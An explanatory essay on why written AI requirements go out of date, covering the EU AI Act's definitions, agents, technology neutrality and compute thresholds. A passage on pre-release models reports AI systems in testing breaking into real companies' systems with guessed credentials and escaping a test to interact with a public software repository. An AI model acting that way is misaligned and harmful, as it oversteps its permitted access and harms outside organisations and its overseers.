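# Writing AI requirements that still mean something when they are enforced

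## How a written AI requirement falls behind the technology

A requirement is a sentence in a law, annex, standard or contract that someone must meet and someone else can enforce. Governments and large buyers now write many requirements for artificial intelligence, usually well before anyone has to comply. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the EU has since changed when parts of it apply. Some of the wording that officials will enforce in the late 2020s was therefore written before ChatGPT existed.

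### The parts of a requirement

Here is an invented example, of a kind that a legislature might adopt at the end of 2026:

> From 1 January 2029, a company that offers the public a chatbot trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations must keep the chatbot's rate of dangerous answers below 1 per cent, as measured by the test in the 2026 edition of Standard S.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step; developers count these steps to express how much computation went into training a model. The sentence has five parts:

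- Coverage (who and what it applies to): companies that offer the public a chatbot above a certain amount of training computation.
- Demand (what they must do): keep dangerous answers below 1 per cent.
- Test (how anyone can tell): a measured rate on a set procedure.
- Reference (what outside text it leans on): the 2026 edition of Standard S.
- Date (when it starts to bind): 1 January 2029.

Each part of a requirement can go out of date separately. The procedure for changing the requirement usually appears elsewhere, and it depends mostly on the kind of document that contains the requirement. The durations below are order-of-magnitude estimates, and individual documents differ widely from them.

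| Document | What it is | Time to write | Time to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A law that a legislature passes | Two to four years for a large one | Often as long again; many go a decade untouched |
| Annex | A technical list attached to a law | Written along with the law | Months to two years if the law lets an executive body amend it; otherwise as slow as the statute |
| Standard | A technical document from a standards body | One and a half to three years, sometimes more | Revision roughly every five years |
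| Guidance | A regulator's account of how it reads a law | Weeks to a year | About the same, though a regulator can withdraw it overnight |
| Contract | An agreement between a buyer and a supplier | Weeks, or up to two years with a public tender | Whenever both sides agree; otherwise at renewal |
| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that one system is safe enough for one use | Months | Weeks to months, with each new version |

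The documents that bind the most people are generally the slowest to change, so regulators move their decisions into faster ones. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how US agencies, anticipating lawsuits, have come to put formal rules through so many layers of analysis and review that they often issue guidance instead. Administrative lawyers call this stiffening of the rulemaking process "ossification". Guidance arrives sooner, but the public has less say in it.

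### How requirements fail with age

A requirement can come to describe systems that nobody builds anymore. In the 1970s and 1980s, much AI research went into "expert systems", programs that relied on rules and ready-made answers typed in by specialists. A law that defined AI that way in 1985 would have covered almost none of the systems that came after. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) recounts that history and sums up the newer technique, machine learning, as "data-driven predictions". He offered the phrase as a rough rule of thumb, and it suited the spam filters and credit scores of the time. As a legal definition, it would already be a poor fit for a system that writes software and operates a computer by itself. The word "chatbot" in the invented requirement could become outdated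 in the same way.

A requirement can also keep its wording but come to cover the wrong systems or the wrong people. The US Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to target hackers who broke into sensitive government and financial networks. One provision penalised anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a covered computer. In 1996 Congress extended the Act to more or less any machine connected to the internet, and over the following years computers and smartphones became common. On one reading, an employee who checked private email at work against company policy was now breaking a federal anti-hacking law. The federal appeals courts disagreed about that reading until the Supreme Court settled the question in 2021, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons. The Court held, by six votes to three, that people exceed their authorised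 access only when they obtain information they were not entitled to obtain at all, whatever their motive. Dickinson presents this as society changing around a fixed text, which is only partly fair because Congress itself widened the Act's coverage in 1996. But the key phrase did stay the same while the group it applied to grew from a few specialists to almost everyone.

A requirement can also become so easy to meet that compliance no longer makes anyone safer. By 2029 developers will have had the 2026 edition of Standard S for years, and they can train on questions like the ones in its test until any chatbot passes. The danger may also have shifted from what a model tells its user to what it does with the user's accounts, while the requirement still covers only answers. Older fields have had similar problems. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reports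 that environmental impact assessments rarely informed decisions in advance as their designers had hoped, and instead drifted to easier questions or "degraded into largely procedural requirements".

A requirement as vague as "companies must ensure that their AI systems are safe" will never go out of date, but it doesn't tell a company what to do and gives a regulator little with which to prove a breach. From 1995 to 1998, Montana replaced daytime speed limits for cars with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. The state's supreme court ended this by holding the standard too vague to enforce. Evidence from inside AI companies also suggests that vague rules don't help much, though less directly. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies that interviewed, surveyed or observed people who work on AI in industry. Companies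 had adopted more guidelines, toolkits and policies, but few of these fitted their staff's particular products and workflows. The review warns policymakers against rules that are "too high-level or disconnected from day-to-day implementation". These studies are about what staff can use, and a court might still find a way to apply a vague duty after a disaster, but such a duty does very little to guide conduct beforehand.

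Together, these failures give a three-part test. A requirement is still meaningful on the day of enforcement if it picks out the systems its authors had in mind, if someone can check whether a company complies, and if compliance still reduces the risk that prompted it. The general duty to be safe passes the first part but fails the second. The invented chatbot rule could still pass the second part in 2029, because a laboratory could run the 2026 test and report a percentage even if the rule no longer picked out the intended systems or reduced the risk. Outdated requirements are hard to notice because they tend to remain checkable after they fail the other two parts, so inspections continue and companies keep filing results.

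### The arithmetic of a two-year wait

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, offers one way to measure how much AI can change between the drafting of a requirement and its enforcement. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that an AI model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks and compared the models' success rates with those times. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

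Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. If the doubling time is $d$ and the lag between writing and enforcement is $L$, the horizon grows over the lag by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}.$$

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a 24-month lag allows about $24/3.6 \approx 6.7$ doublings, which multiplies the horizon by $2^{6.7}$, or roughly 100. A one-year lag gives a factor of ten, and a three-year lag a factor of a thousand. Kinniment and colleagues estimate a horizon of up to 27 hours for the best public models. On this arithmetic, the horizon would be up to 2,700 hours when the invented chatbot rule took effect, which is well over a year of full-time work for one person.

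This is not a forecast, partly because the pace has changed before. In a note on its updated test suite, METR (2026) gave the doubling time over 2019 to 2025 as 196 days, which means the horizon grows by a factor of about 13 over a two-year lag. A drafter who relied on that trend in March 2025, when the horizon was about an hour, would have expected about nine hours by November 2026. The actual figure was up to 27 hours, although METR had by then moved to newer and harder tasks, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. The next change of pace could just as well be a slowdown.

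The tasks are also mostly software tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can easily train models in these fields because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have accelerated in the same way on work that is harder to check.

It is also unclear what a hundredfold increase in time horizon means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time seems more robust.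 ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human timings throughout the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant. The horizons changed far more, by a factor of 2.3 in either direction under one plausible error. Even a 10 per cent error in a 3.6-month doubling time means that the hundredfold increase over two years could be anywhere from about 67-fold to 170-fold.

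The sharpest criticism comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their own internal use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's, and the gap is widening. Even if Naam is right and the horizon on messy real work doubles only once a year, it would still grow fourfold during a two-year wait, easily enough to make a requirement that names a capability or fixes a score outdated.

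The arithmetic applies only to the parts of a requirement that depend on what models can do. A duty to tell people why a bank refused them a loan, for example, does not become outdated when models get better at programming.

### The dilemma of control and the case for doing less

David Collingridge gave the classic statement of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), long before anyone drafted an AI law. Genus and Stirling quote it in full in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early on, when people can still steer a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling also list the remedies he proposed, which include keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes, and preferring decisions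 that people can later correct. For drafters, the last remedy is a reason to decide how a requirement can be amended at the same time as they decide what it demands.

Decades of experience have made the dilemma less daunting. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that industrial countries have managed many new technologies well, especially when the technology was new but the harm it caused was familiar. A new kind of engine, for example, still emits known pollutants, and rules on car exhaust came late but caught up. Two qualifications matter for AI. Catching up counts as success only if the damage done in the meantime is reversible. The article also lists technologies whose capabilities are "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" among the hard cases, and that description fits general-purpose AI models fairly well.

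People often confuse the "pacing problem" with Collingridge's related idea. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, argue that science and technology have sped up while legal and ethical oversight has slowed down. In his chapter of that book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Gary Marchant blames gridlocked legislatures, ossified regulators and slow courts, and says the result is obsolete rules for some problems and no meaningful oversight for others. The two ideas call for different solutions, because a legislature that could amend its laws every week would solve the pacing problem but still not know in advance which harms to legislate against.

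Dickinson accepts most of this diagnosis but draws the opposite of the usual lesson. He argues that if lawmakers are slow and cannot foresee how a technology will develop, they should mostly refrain from writing special rules for it. Fraud committed with a language model is still fraud, and the general law of contract, negligence and consumer protection already applies. His argument relies on the distinction between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles its content in advance, which makes it hard to write but easy to apply. A standard, such as a duty of reasonable care, is easy to write because it leaves the content to whoever judges the case, but it is hard to predict how it will be applied. When facts change faster than a legislature can amend its rules, courts applying standards will usually respond sooner. Dickinson would also let innovation go ahead by default and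 have the law address injuries once they occur.

Dickinson's point about foresight is strong, but his confidence in courts is less convincing. In his main example, the Supreme Court first ruled on the computer-crime act thirty-five years after it passed. He also concedes that Congress tried to write the Copyright Act of 1976 in technology-neutral terms, and that home video recorders and then streaming still produced disputes it had not foreseen. General law can also leave gaps. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that most discrimination statutes protect listed characteristics such as skin colour, so they do not cover an AI system that unfairly sorts people into new groups unrelated to those characteristics. He wanted new rules for each sector because he thought AI in general was too varied for one set. Waiting for an injury before acting is also a poor policy when the injury could be very large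 or permanent.

An example in a footnote to Dickinson's article suggests that how well a rule ages depends more on what it specifies than on how specific it is. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US law of 1974, requires lenders who turn an applicant down to provide a statement of reasons. Dickinson cites it as a definite rule, the type he expects to age badly. Yet in 2022 the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, needed only a circular to apply it to complex algorithms. The bureau read the duty as ruling out models too opaque to yield specific reasons for a refusal. The duty specifies what the applicant must receive but leaves open how the lender reaches the decision, and it has aged better than the vaguer phrase "exceeds authorized access".

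## Definitions and lists that decide what is covered

A drafter can say which systems a rule covers by describing how they work, what they do, or what people use them for. Suppose a legislature is worried about software that picks job applicants. It could regulate "neural networks" (a definition by technique), "systems that learn from data how to rank, predict or recommend" (by function), or "any system an employer uses to choose whom to interview" (by use).

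If a rule defines AI by technique, an engineer can usually tell whether a product contains, say, a neural network, but a supplier that switches to another technique escapes the rule, even if the new product treats applicants just as badly. A definition by function still covers the new product, but its boundaries are less clear, because a spreadsheet can also make predictions. A definition by use requires no theory of what AI is, but it works only if someone can tell in advance what a product is for.

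Legislators often mix definitions based on technique, function and use. Stanford HAI's *The European Commission’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) quotes a five-part definition of AI from a US defence statute for the 2019 fiscal year. One part covers systems that perform tasks "without significant human oversight", and another covers "a set of techniques, including machine learning". The EU relied on each of the three approaches at different points in drafting its AI Act, so the Act's history gives some evidence about each.

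### From a list of techniques to a definition by function

The EU's own expert group had defined AI by function, as systems that "given a complex goal, act in the physical or digital dimension" (quoted in *What is AI*). The Commission's proposal of April 2021 relied on technique instead. It defined an AI system as software "developed with one or more of the techniques and approaches listed in Annex I" that could produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of "human-defined objectives". Annex I, which the Commission would have had the power to update, listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches such as expert systems, and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". A European Parliament summary called the result a "single future-proof definition of AI".

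The proposed definition would have covered almost any program that calculates something useful. A shop that forecasts ice-cream sales by fitting a line to last summer's figures uses a statistical approach, and a route planner uses a search method. Eleven days after the proposal came out, a blog post titled *Everything is an AI Technique* (2021) said of the annex, "It includes everything, and that’s great!" In *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a compilation of comments from member states, Ireland worried that the definition would capture ordinary automated processes. Another comment, in a document from the Council of the European Union, pointed out that the word "software" might leave out AI built purely in hardware.

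A technique list is useful mainly because people can tell what is on it. To keep this list from becoming outdated, the drafters made it so broad that it no longer separated AI from ordinary computing. Industry groups wanted a definition limited to machine learning, which would have been clearer but would have exempted any supplier that used other techniques.

The final Act dropped the list. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for the think tank CERRE, explains that leading jurisdictions had meanwhile agreed on a common definition through the OECD, and that the Act follows it closely. Article 3(1) now covers a "machine-based system" with "varying levels of autonomy" that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The term "machine-based" deals with the hardware problem. The system's objectives may be "explicit or implicit",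 so nobody has to show that a person spelled them out.

Whether a program meets the definition depends on the word "infers". A payroll program that applies tax rates typed in by staff does not meet it, because people wrote all of the program's rules. A program that has learned from past hiring decisions how to rank applicants does, and so does ChatGPT. Meyers and colleagues note that the ability to infer counts whether it comes from formal logic, labelled examples or trial and error. It remains unclear whether simple statistical models are covered. The Commission has issued guidelines on what the definition includes, which Meyers and colleagues consider less technology-neutral than the Act.

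### The list of uses and the arrival of ChatGPT

Meeting the definition of an AI system has few consequences by itself. The heavy duties, such as risk management, human oversight and an assessment before sale, apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. The others appear in Annex III, which lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and border control. Annex III describes each system by how it is "intended to be used", so it covers a hiring tool whatever technology the tool contains, but it can miss a system whose maker had no particular use in mind.

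OpenAI launched such a system, ChatGPT, in November 2022, while Parliament and the member states were still negotiating. The 2021 definition of AI would clearly have covered it, since machine learning was the first item in Annex I. But "answering questions about anything" was not a listed high-risk use, so OpenAI would have had to do little more than tell people they were talking to a machine. The list of uses had gone out of date while the list of techniques still covered the new system, even though lawyers usually expect regulation by use to last longer.

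Meyers and colleagues identify two assumptions that ChatGPT upset. The drafters had expected each AI system to have a specific purpose, and its seller to be responsible for the model inside it. OpenAI's model could do things nobody had planned for, and other companies could build their own products on it.

The original design held whoever sold the finished system responsible for it, wherever the model came from. Meyers and colleagues give several reasons why lawmakers didn't keep that design. Sellers of systems said they couldn't answer for risks that came from the model, while model developers said they couldn't answer for risks that arose only in someone else's product. Some risks also seemed to come from the models themselves, regardless of how they were used. The negotiators therefore added a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which Article 3(63) defines as models that show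 "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". France, Germany and Italy objected to stricter rules for the largest models, arguing that the Act was supposed to regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself.

The new definition covers the model behind ChatGPT, however the model is used. But it also has a gap, because a very advanced model could be too specialised to count as general-purpose. For example, a model that only designed proteins might fall outside the chapter, however dangerous its designs were.

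### Agents and the assumption of a finished product

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of steps, using tools such as email, a web browser or a payment system, without a person approving each step. The EU AI Act has no legal category for agents, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) finds that they meet every element of the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). "Varying levels of autonomy" covers both an agent that asks for approval before every action and one that never asks, and "adaptiveness after deployment" covers an agent that keeps information from earlier sessions. The functional definition therefore covers a type of product that companies had barely begun to sell when the negotiators settled the text.

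The list of uses works less well for general-purpose agents. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one with the same architecture that summarises meetings is subject to at most some transparency duties. A general office agent might do both. Nannini and colleagues say a company that sells such an agent can either exclude the listed uses by contract and by technical limits, or build the whole product to the strictest standard that foreseeable uses would require. Meyers and colleagues point out that the strict option would extend the high-risk rules to many uses that the legislature chose not to cover with them. They also argue that much of the risk depends on the customer, who sets the agent's goals and permissions, whereas the Act puts most duties on the provider.

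A deeper difficulty is that the Act belongs to a family of EU product laws that also govern toys and pressure vessels, and its procedure for high-risk systems treats them like those products. The provider states an intended purpose, assesses the system against the Act's requirements and then places it on the market. The system needs a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", meaning a later change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. This procedure makes sense if the properties that matter stay fixed until someone issues a new version.

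Nannini and colleagues distinguish several ways an agent can change after sale. Choosing among tools in a documented catalogue, or looking up documents before answering, is not a modification if the company tested and recorded this behaviour beforehand. Continuing to train on users' data may well count as one if the original assessment didn't cover it. The hardest case is gradual drift, in which an agent finds new ways to combine its tools or accumulates memories until it behaves in ways nobody assessed.

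Suppose a company buys an agent to book meetings. Over several months, the agent stores notes on whom the manager likes to see and begins offering some job applicants earlier interviews than others. It has drifted from an unlisted use towards recruitment, which Annex III lists, even though nobody has released a new version or decided to change anything.

Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, a software change creates a new product if it meets three conditions. The change must alter the product's original functions, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate; it must change the nature of the hazard or raise the level of risk; and someone must then make the modified product available or put it into service. This test is hard to apply to the meeting agent. Its behaviour changed gradually, so there is no single change to examine, and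 the same copy has been running throughout, so it is unclear whether anyone has made a modified product available. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch "the deepest structural tension in the current regulatory framework".

They conclude that a provider that cannot trace such drift cannot lawfully place a high-risk agent on the market, because it could not show that the agent still meets the requirements it was assessed against. The reasoning is sound, but no authority had tested it when they wrote in April 2026, and the high-risk duties did not yet apply. They propose saving regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies, monitoring its behaviour against the original assessment, and reassessing it when it moves too far. This would let a provider date and measure gradual drift, but it would not fix another weakness in the wording. A change that the provider foresaw does not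 count as a modification, so providers have a reason to describe the expected behaviour as broadly as an assessor will accept.

### Models that had not reached the market

In 2026 the same product logic caused trouble before a system's release. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model taking a cybersecurity test had broken into three real companies' systems, using details it found on the web and login credentials it guessed. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported similar incidents. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, asked lawyers and officials whether the Act covers a model that does damage while its developer is testing it.

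The Commission answered that developers of the most advanced models must manage systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation built around "placing on the market" and "putting into service", and a model in testing has gone through neither. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release. Read literally, that exclusion could cover the models that caused the incidents.

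The Commission seems to be acting on its broader reading. It has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report that the Act required after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository. By October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies that broadly.

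Even if the Commission is right about coverage, some of its remedies don't suit these cases well. Since August 2026 the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. A recall does little about a model that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin also told Soares that a company can say it has shut down the model and moved to a different one.

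### The dispute over technology-neutral drafting

EU institutions have called the AI Act technology-neutral since the first proposal, but people use the term in different ways. Meyers and colleagues distinguish a principle of fairness (treat technologies alike if they do the same job), a drafting aim (write laws that last) and a policy of restraint (let customers choose which technology wins). In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops argued that a law should be general about technology only as far as legal certainty allows. One way to do this is to put general wording in the statute and technical detail in lower-level rules. Chris Reed's *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007) distinguished laws that are indifferent to technology, such as a ban on fraud, from laws that single out a technology without favouring one way of building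 it. Indifference works well when the harm is the same whatever tool someone uses. The AI Act singles out AI, so it can at most be neutral between ways of building it.

European telecoms law shows that neutral wording can last but can also fail. A 2002 directive defined communications networks by their function, as systems that convey signals, and that definition has covered many new technologies since. The same directive defined a communications service as one that consists "wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals". This looked just as neutral, but the drafters had traditional telephone companies in mind. Internet calling services such as Skype ran on other companies' networks, and many of them escaped duties that telephone companies had to meet, though the EU's Court of Justice held in 2019 that Skype's paid calls to ordinary phone numbers did count as a communications service. A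 later law rewrote the definition to include internet calling. Meyers and colleagues conclude from this that a definition can avoid naming a technology and still depend on how an industry is organised. The AI Act's term "placing on the market" is a good example.

Other scholars object to neutrality itself. In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), Paul Ohm defended laws that name a technology precisely because they go out of date. Legislators must then decide whether the police should have the same powers over newer technology, whereas general wording extends those powers without a vote. In *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), Brad Greenberg criticised the general wording of US copyright law because courts must guess how it applies to devices nobody had imagined, while specific wording can at least make people's rights and obligations clear.

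The AI Act's history supports Greenberg's complaint about clarity. Companies wanted to know whether their products were AI systems and whether their models were general-purpose, and the Commission had to issue guidelines on both questions. *Delegating the law of artificial intelligence*, a doctoral thesis from the European University Institute, treats technology-neutral regulation as a form of delegation and finds gaps in competence and legitimacy. The Act's definitions fit that description because they left specific choices open, and officials made many of them after the elected legislators had finished.

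Ohm's argument has much weaker support. The technique list disappeared before it could become outdated, so it never forced a rethink. ChatGPT did force one, but by exposing a gap in the list of uses, and lawmakers could respond quickly only because they had not yet passed the Act. His argument also suits laws that give the state power better than laws that protect people from companies, because citizens keep their privacy if a surveillance power lapses but lose protection if a safety duty lapses, in both cases until the legislature acts.

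Commentators disagree about whether the rewriting of the AI Act in 2022 and 2023 is an example to follow or to avoid. *LLMs Meet the AI Act* uses it to illustrate the danger of revising a law every time the technology advances. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* argues that rules meant to last unchanged cannot govern AI, and proposes modular rules that adapt as conditions change. Both positions are too general for this Act, because its functional definition covered agents without amendment but its list of uses needed a new chapter before the Act became law.

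The CERRE paper, which had support from Amazon and Microsoft among others, makes the narrower objection that the EU abandoned neutrality when it began to classify models by the computation used to train them. This description is accurate, because training computation is a fact about how a developer built a model, not about what the model does. But it doesn't support the broader complaint by France, Germany and Italy. Meyers and colleagues themselves find the definition of a general-purpose model largely neutral because it depends mostly on what a model can do, so the EU could replace the computation figures and keep the chapter.

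## Numerical thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most advanced and may pose a systemic risk if training it takes more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The model's provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP.

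Drafters set numerical thresholds, such as $10^{25}$ FLOP, on proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for risks they can't measure directly. No model becomes dangerous at exactly that figure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from older fields. US regulators supervise banks more closely if they have at least 250 billion dollars in assets, and the EU puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users.

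A proxy is more useful if people can measure it early. A test score exists only once there is a model to test, and a user count only after release. Developers can estimate training computation before they start. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommend a simple formula:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that are active at each step, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A much more detailed calculation differs by only about 6 per cent.

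Other proxies have worse problems. A headcount threshold would exclude DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with influential models, and include large firms that are only trying AI out. A bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 used a training-cost threshold of $100 million, but accountants can disagree about whether salaries and failed experiments count as training costs. Heim and Koessler (2024) judged training computation the most suitable metric then available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny.

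### How long a fixed number lasts

Suppose the leading developers' training computation is $F$ today and grows by a factor $g$ each year, so that it reaches $Fg^t$ after $t$ years. A developer that uses $r$ times less, but grows at the same pace, will have reached $Fg^t/r$. It crosses a line drawn at today's frontier, $F$, when $g^t = r$, which means that

$$t = \frac{\ln r}{\ln g}.$$

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. With $g = 5$, a developer 100 times behind crosses the threshold after $4.61/1.61 \approx 2.9$ years, and one ten times behind crosses it after 1.4 years. Across Epoch AI's range of fourfold to sixfold growth, the crossing time for the developer 100 times behind varies only between 2.6 and 3.3 years. At fivefold growth, setting the threshold ten times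 higher delays every crossing by 1.4 years.

The hypothetical chatbot rule, written at the end of 2026 and binding from January 2029, sets a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. If a developer's training compute grows fivefold each year, it grows by a factor of 25 in two years. A developer that now trains with $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, a modest amount by current standards, would therefore be covered on the first day of enforcement.

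*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that developers trained only two models with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP in 2020, and that there were at least 324 such models by May 2025. A law that used $10^{23}$ FLOP to single out the most advanced models of 2020 would have covered hundreds of ordinary ones within five years.

Growth in training compute may slow. About a third of the increase since 2018 has come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Developers might reach that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, fivefold annual growth would become roughly threefold, and the developer 100 times behind would need 4.3 years to cross the threshold. But developers could make up the difference by buying more chips.

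The formula assumes that the same computation always yields the same capability, but developers keep finding ways to use computation more efficiently. Epoch AI cites estimates of this gain ranging from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. If $a$ is the annual gain, a new model trained with a tenth of the threshold computation matches the capability the threshold originally represented after $\ln 10/\ln a$ years, or between 1.4 and 3.9 years. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers too many models while also missing some that are as capable as those it was meant to cover.

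No new value solves both problems, because the growing number of models above the threshold is a reason to raise it, while models below it are becoming capable enough to justify lowering it. Erben and colleagues add that society may learn to defend itself against a capability that was once dangerous, which is another reason to raise the threshold. Before deciding which way to move it, a drafter has to decide whether it should track the leading models or a fixed level of capability.

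### Projections and actual counts

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models various lines would cover up to 2028. They started from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which lists models that are, for example, highly cited, expensive to train or widely used, and fitted their projection to the 296 entries from 2017 to 2023. The method has three steps:

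1. Project the world's total computation for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, and they concede that the weights are subjective.
2. Set aside a share for training models that developers release: 40 per cent in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.
3. Divide that share among models of different sizes as developers did in the past. About 90 per cent goes to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest, and most of the rest to models up to ten times smaller than those.

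The computer then draws models at random until it has used up each size group's budget. Kumar and Manning ran this 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives their median results and, in brackets, the range that contains 90 per cent of runs.

| Models covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $10^{25}$ FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
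| Above $10^{26}$ FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model so far, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two rows show absolute thresholds, which are fixed numbers, and the last row shows a relative threshold, which moves with the leading models. The difference is smaller than it looks because the absolute rows count all models to date, while the relative row counts only new ones. Subtracting each year's median from the next gives about 22 new models above $10^{25}$ in 2025 and 48 in 2028. A regulator's yearly intake would therefore roughly double under that threshold but stay flat under the relative one.

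The row is also flat partly because Kumar and Manning assume that developers will keep dividing computation between large and small models as they do now. Under that assumption, the number of models near the top hardly depends on how big the top model is. In the data for 2020 to 2023, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7, 19, 16 and 11, which is uneven but shows no steady rise.

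They tested the method by using it to predict the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90 per cent range. This is limited support, since the data they had fitted included those years. But their main conclusion doesn't depend on a precise forecast. Even at the low end of the range, the EU's threshold covers more than four times as many models at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2024.

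A month later, Epoch AI made a projection from the same database, but extrapolated the number of models instead of a budget of computation. It expected about 10 models above $10^{26}$ FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and over 200 by 2030. The first two figures are close to Kumar and Manning's, but the figure for the start of 2028 is well above their median of 47. Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 range from 61 models if investment stalls to 528 if it booms and spreads to many developers.

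Epoch AI's most recent list of actual models, which runs to mid-2025, identified 33 above $10^{25}$ FLOP and another 22 that were probably below the line but that Epoch AI couldn't rule out. Kumar and Manning had projected between 32 and 64 by the end of that year, so the count was on track to fall within that range. Only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above $10^{26}$, and Epoch AI marked the figure for Claude Opus 4 as speculative. The list ends too early to test any projection for 2026.

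Outsiders also find it hard to tell which models a threshold covers. Many developers no longer publish enough to calculate training computation, so Epoch AI infers some figures from test scores. When it tested this method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, or about half a year's growth in training computation at the current rate. A regulator can demand the figures from developers. Even so, Erben and colleagues' projection of how many models would exceed $10^{25}$ between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

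### Computation that the threshold misses

Training computation became a popular proxy when nearly all of it went into pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls pre-training computation a good example of how a proxy can go wrong, because two other uses of computation have become more important. One is reinforcement learning, in which a developer lets the model attempt tasks and adjusts it according to how well it does. The other is test-time compute, the computation a model uses when it runs. A developer or user can often get better answers by letting a model work for longer.

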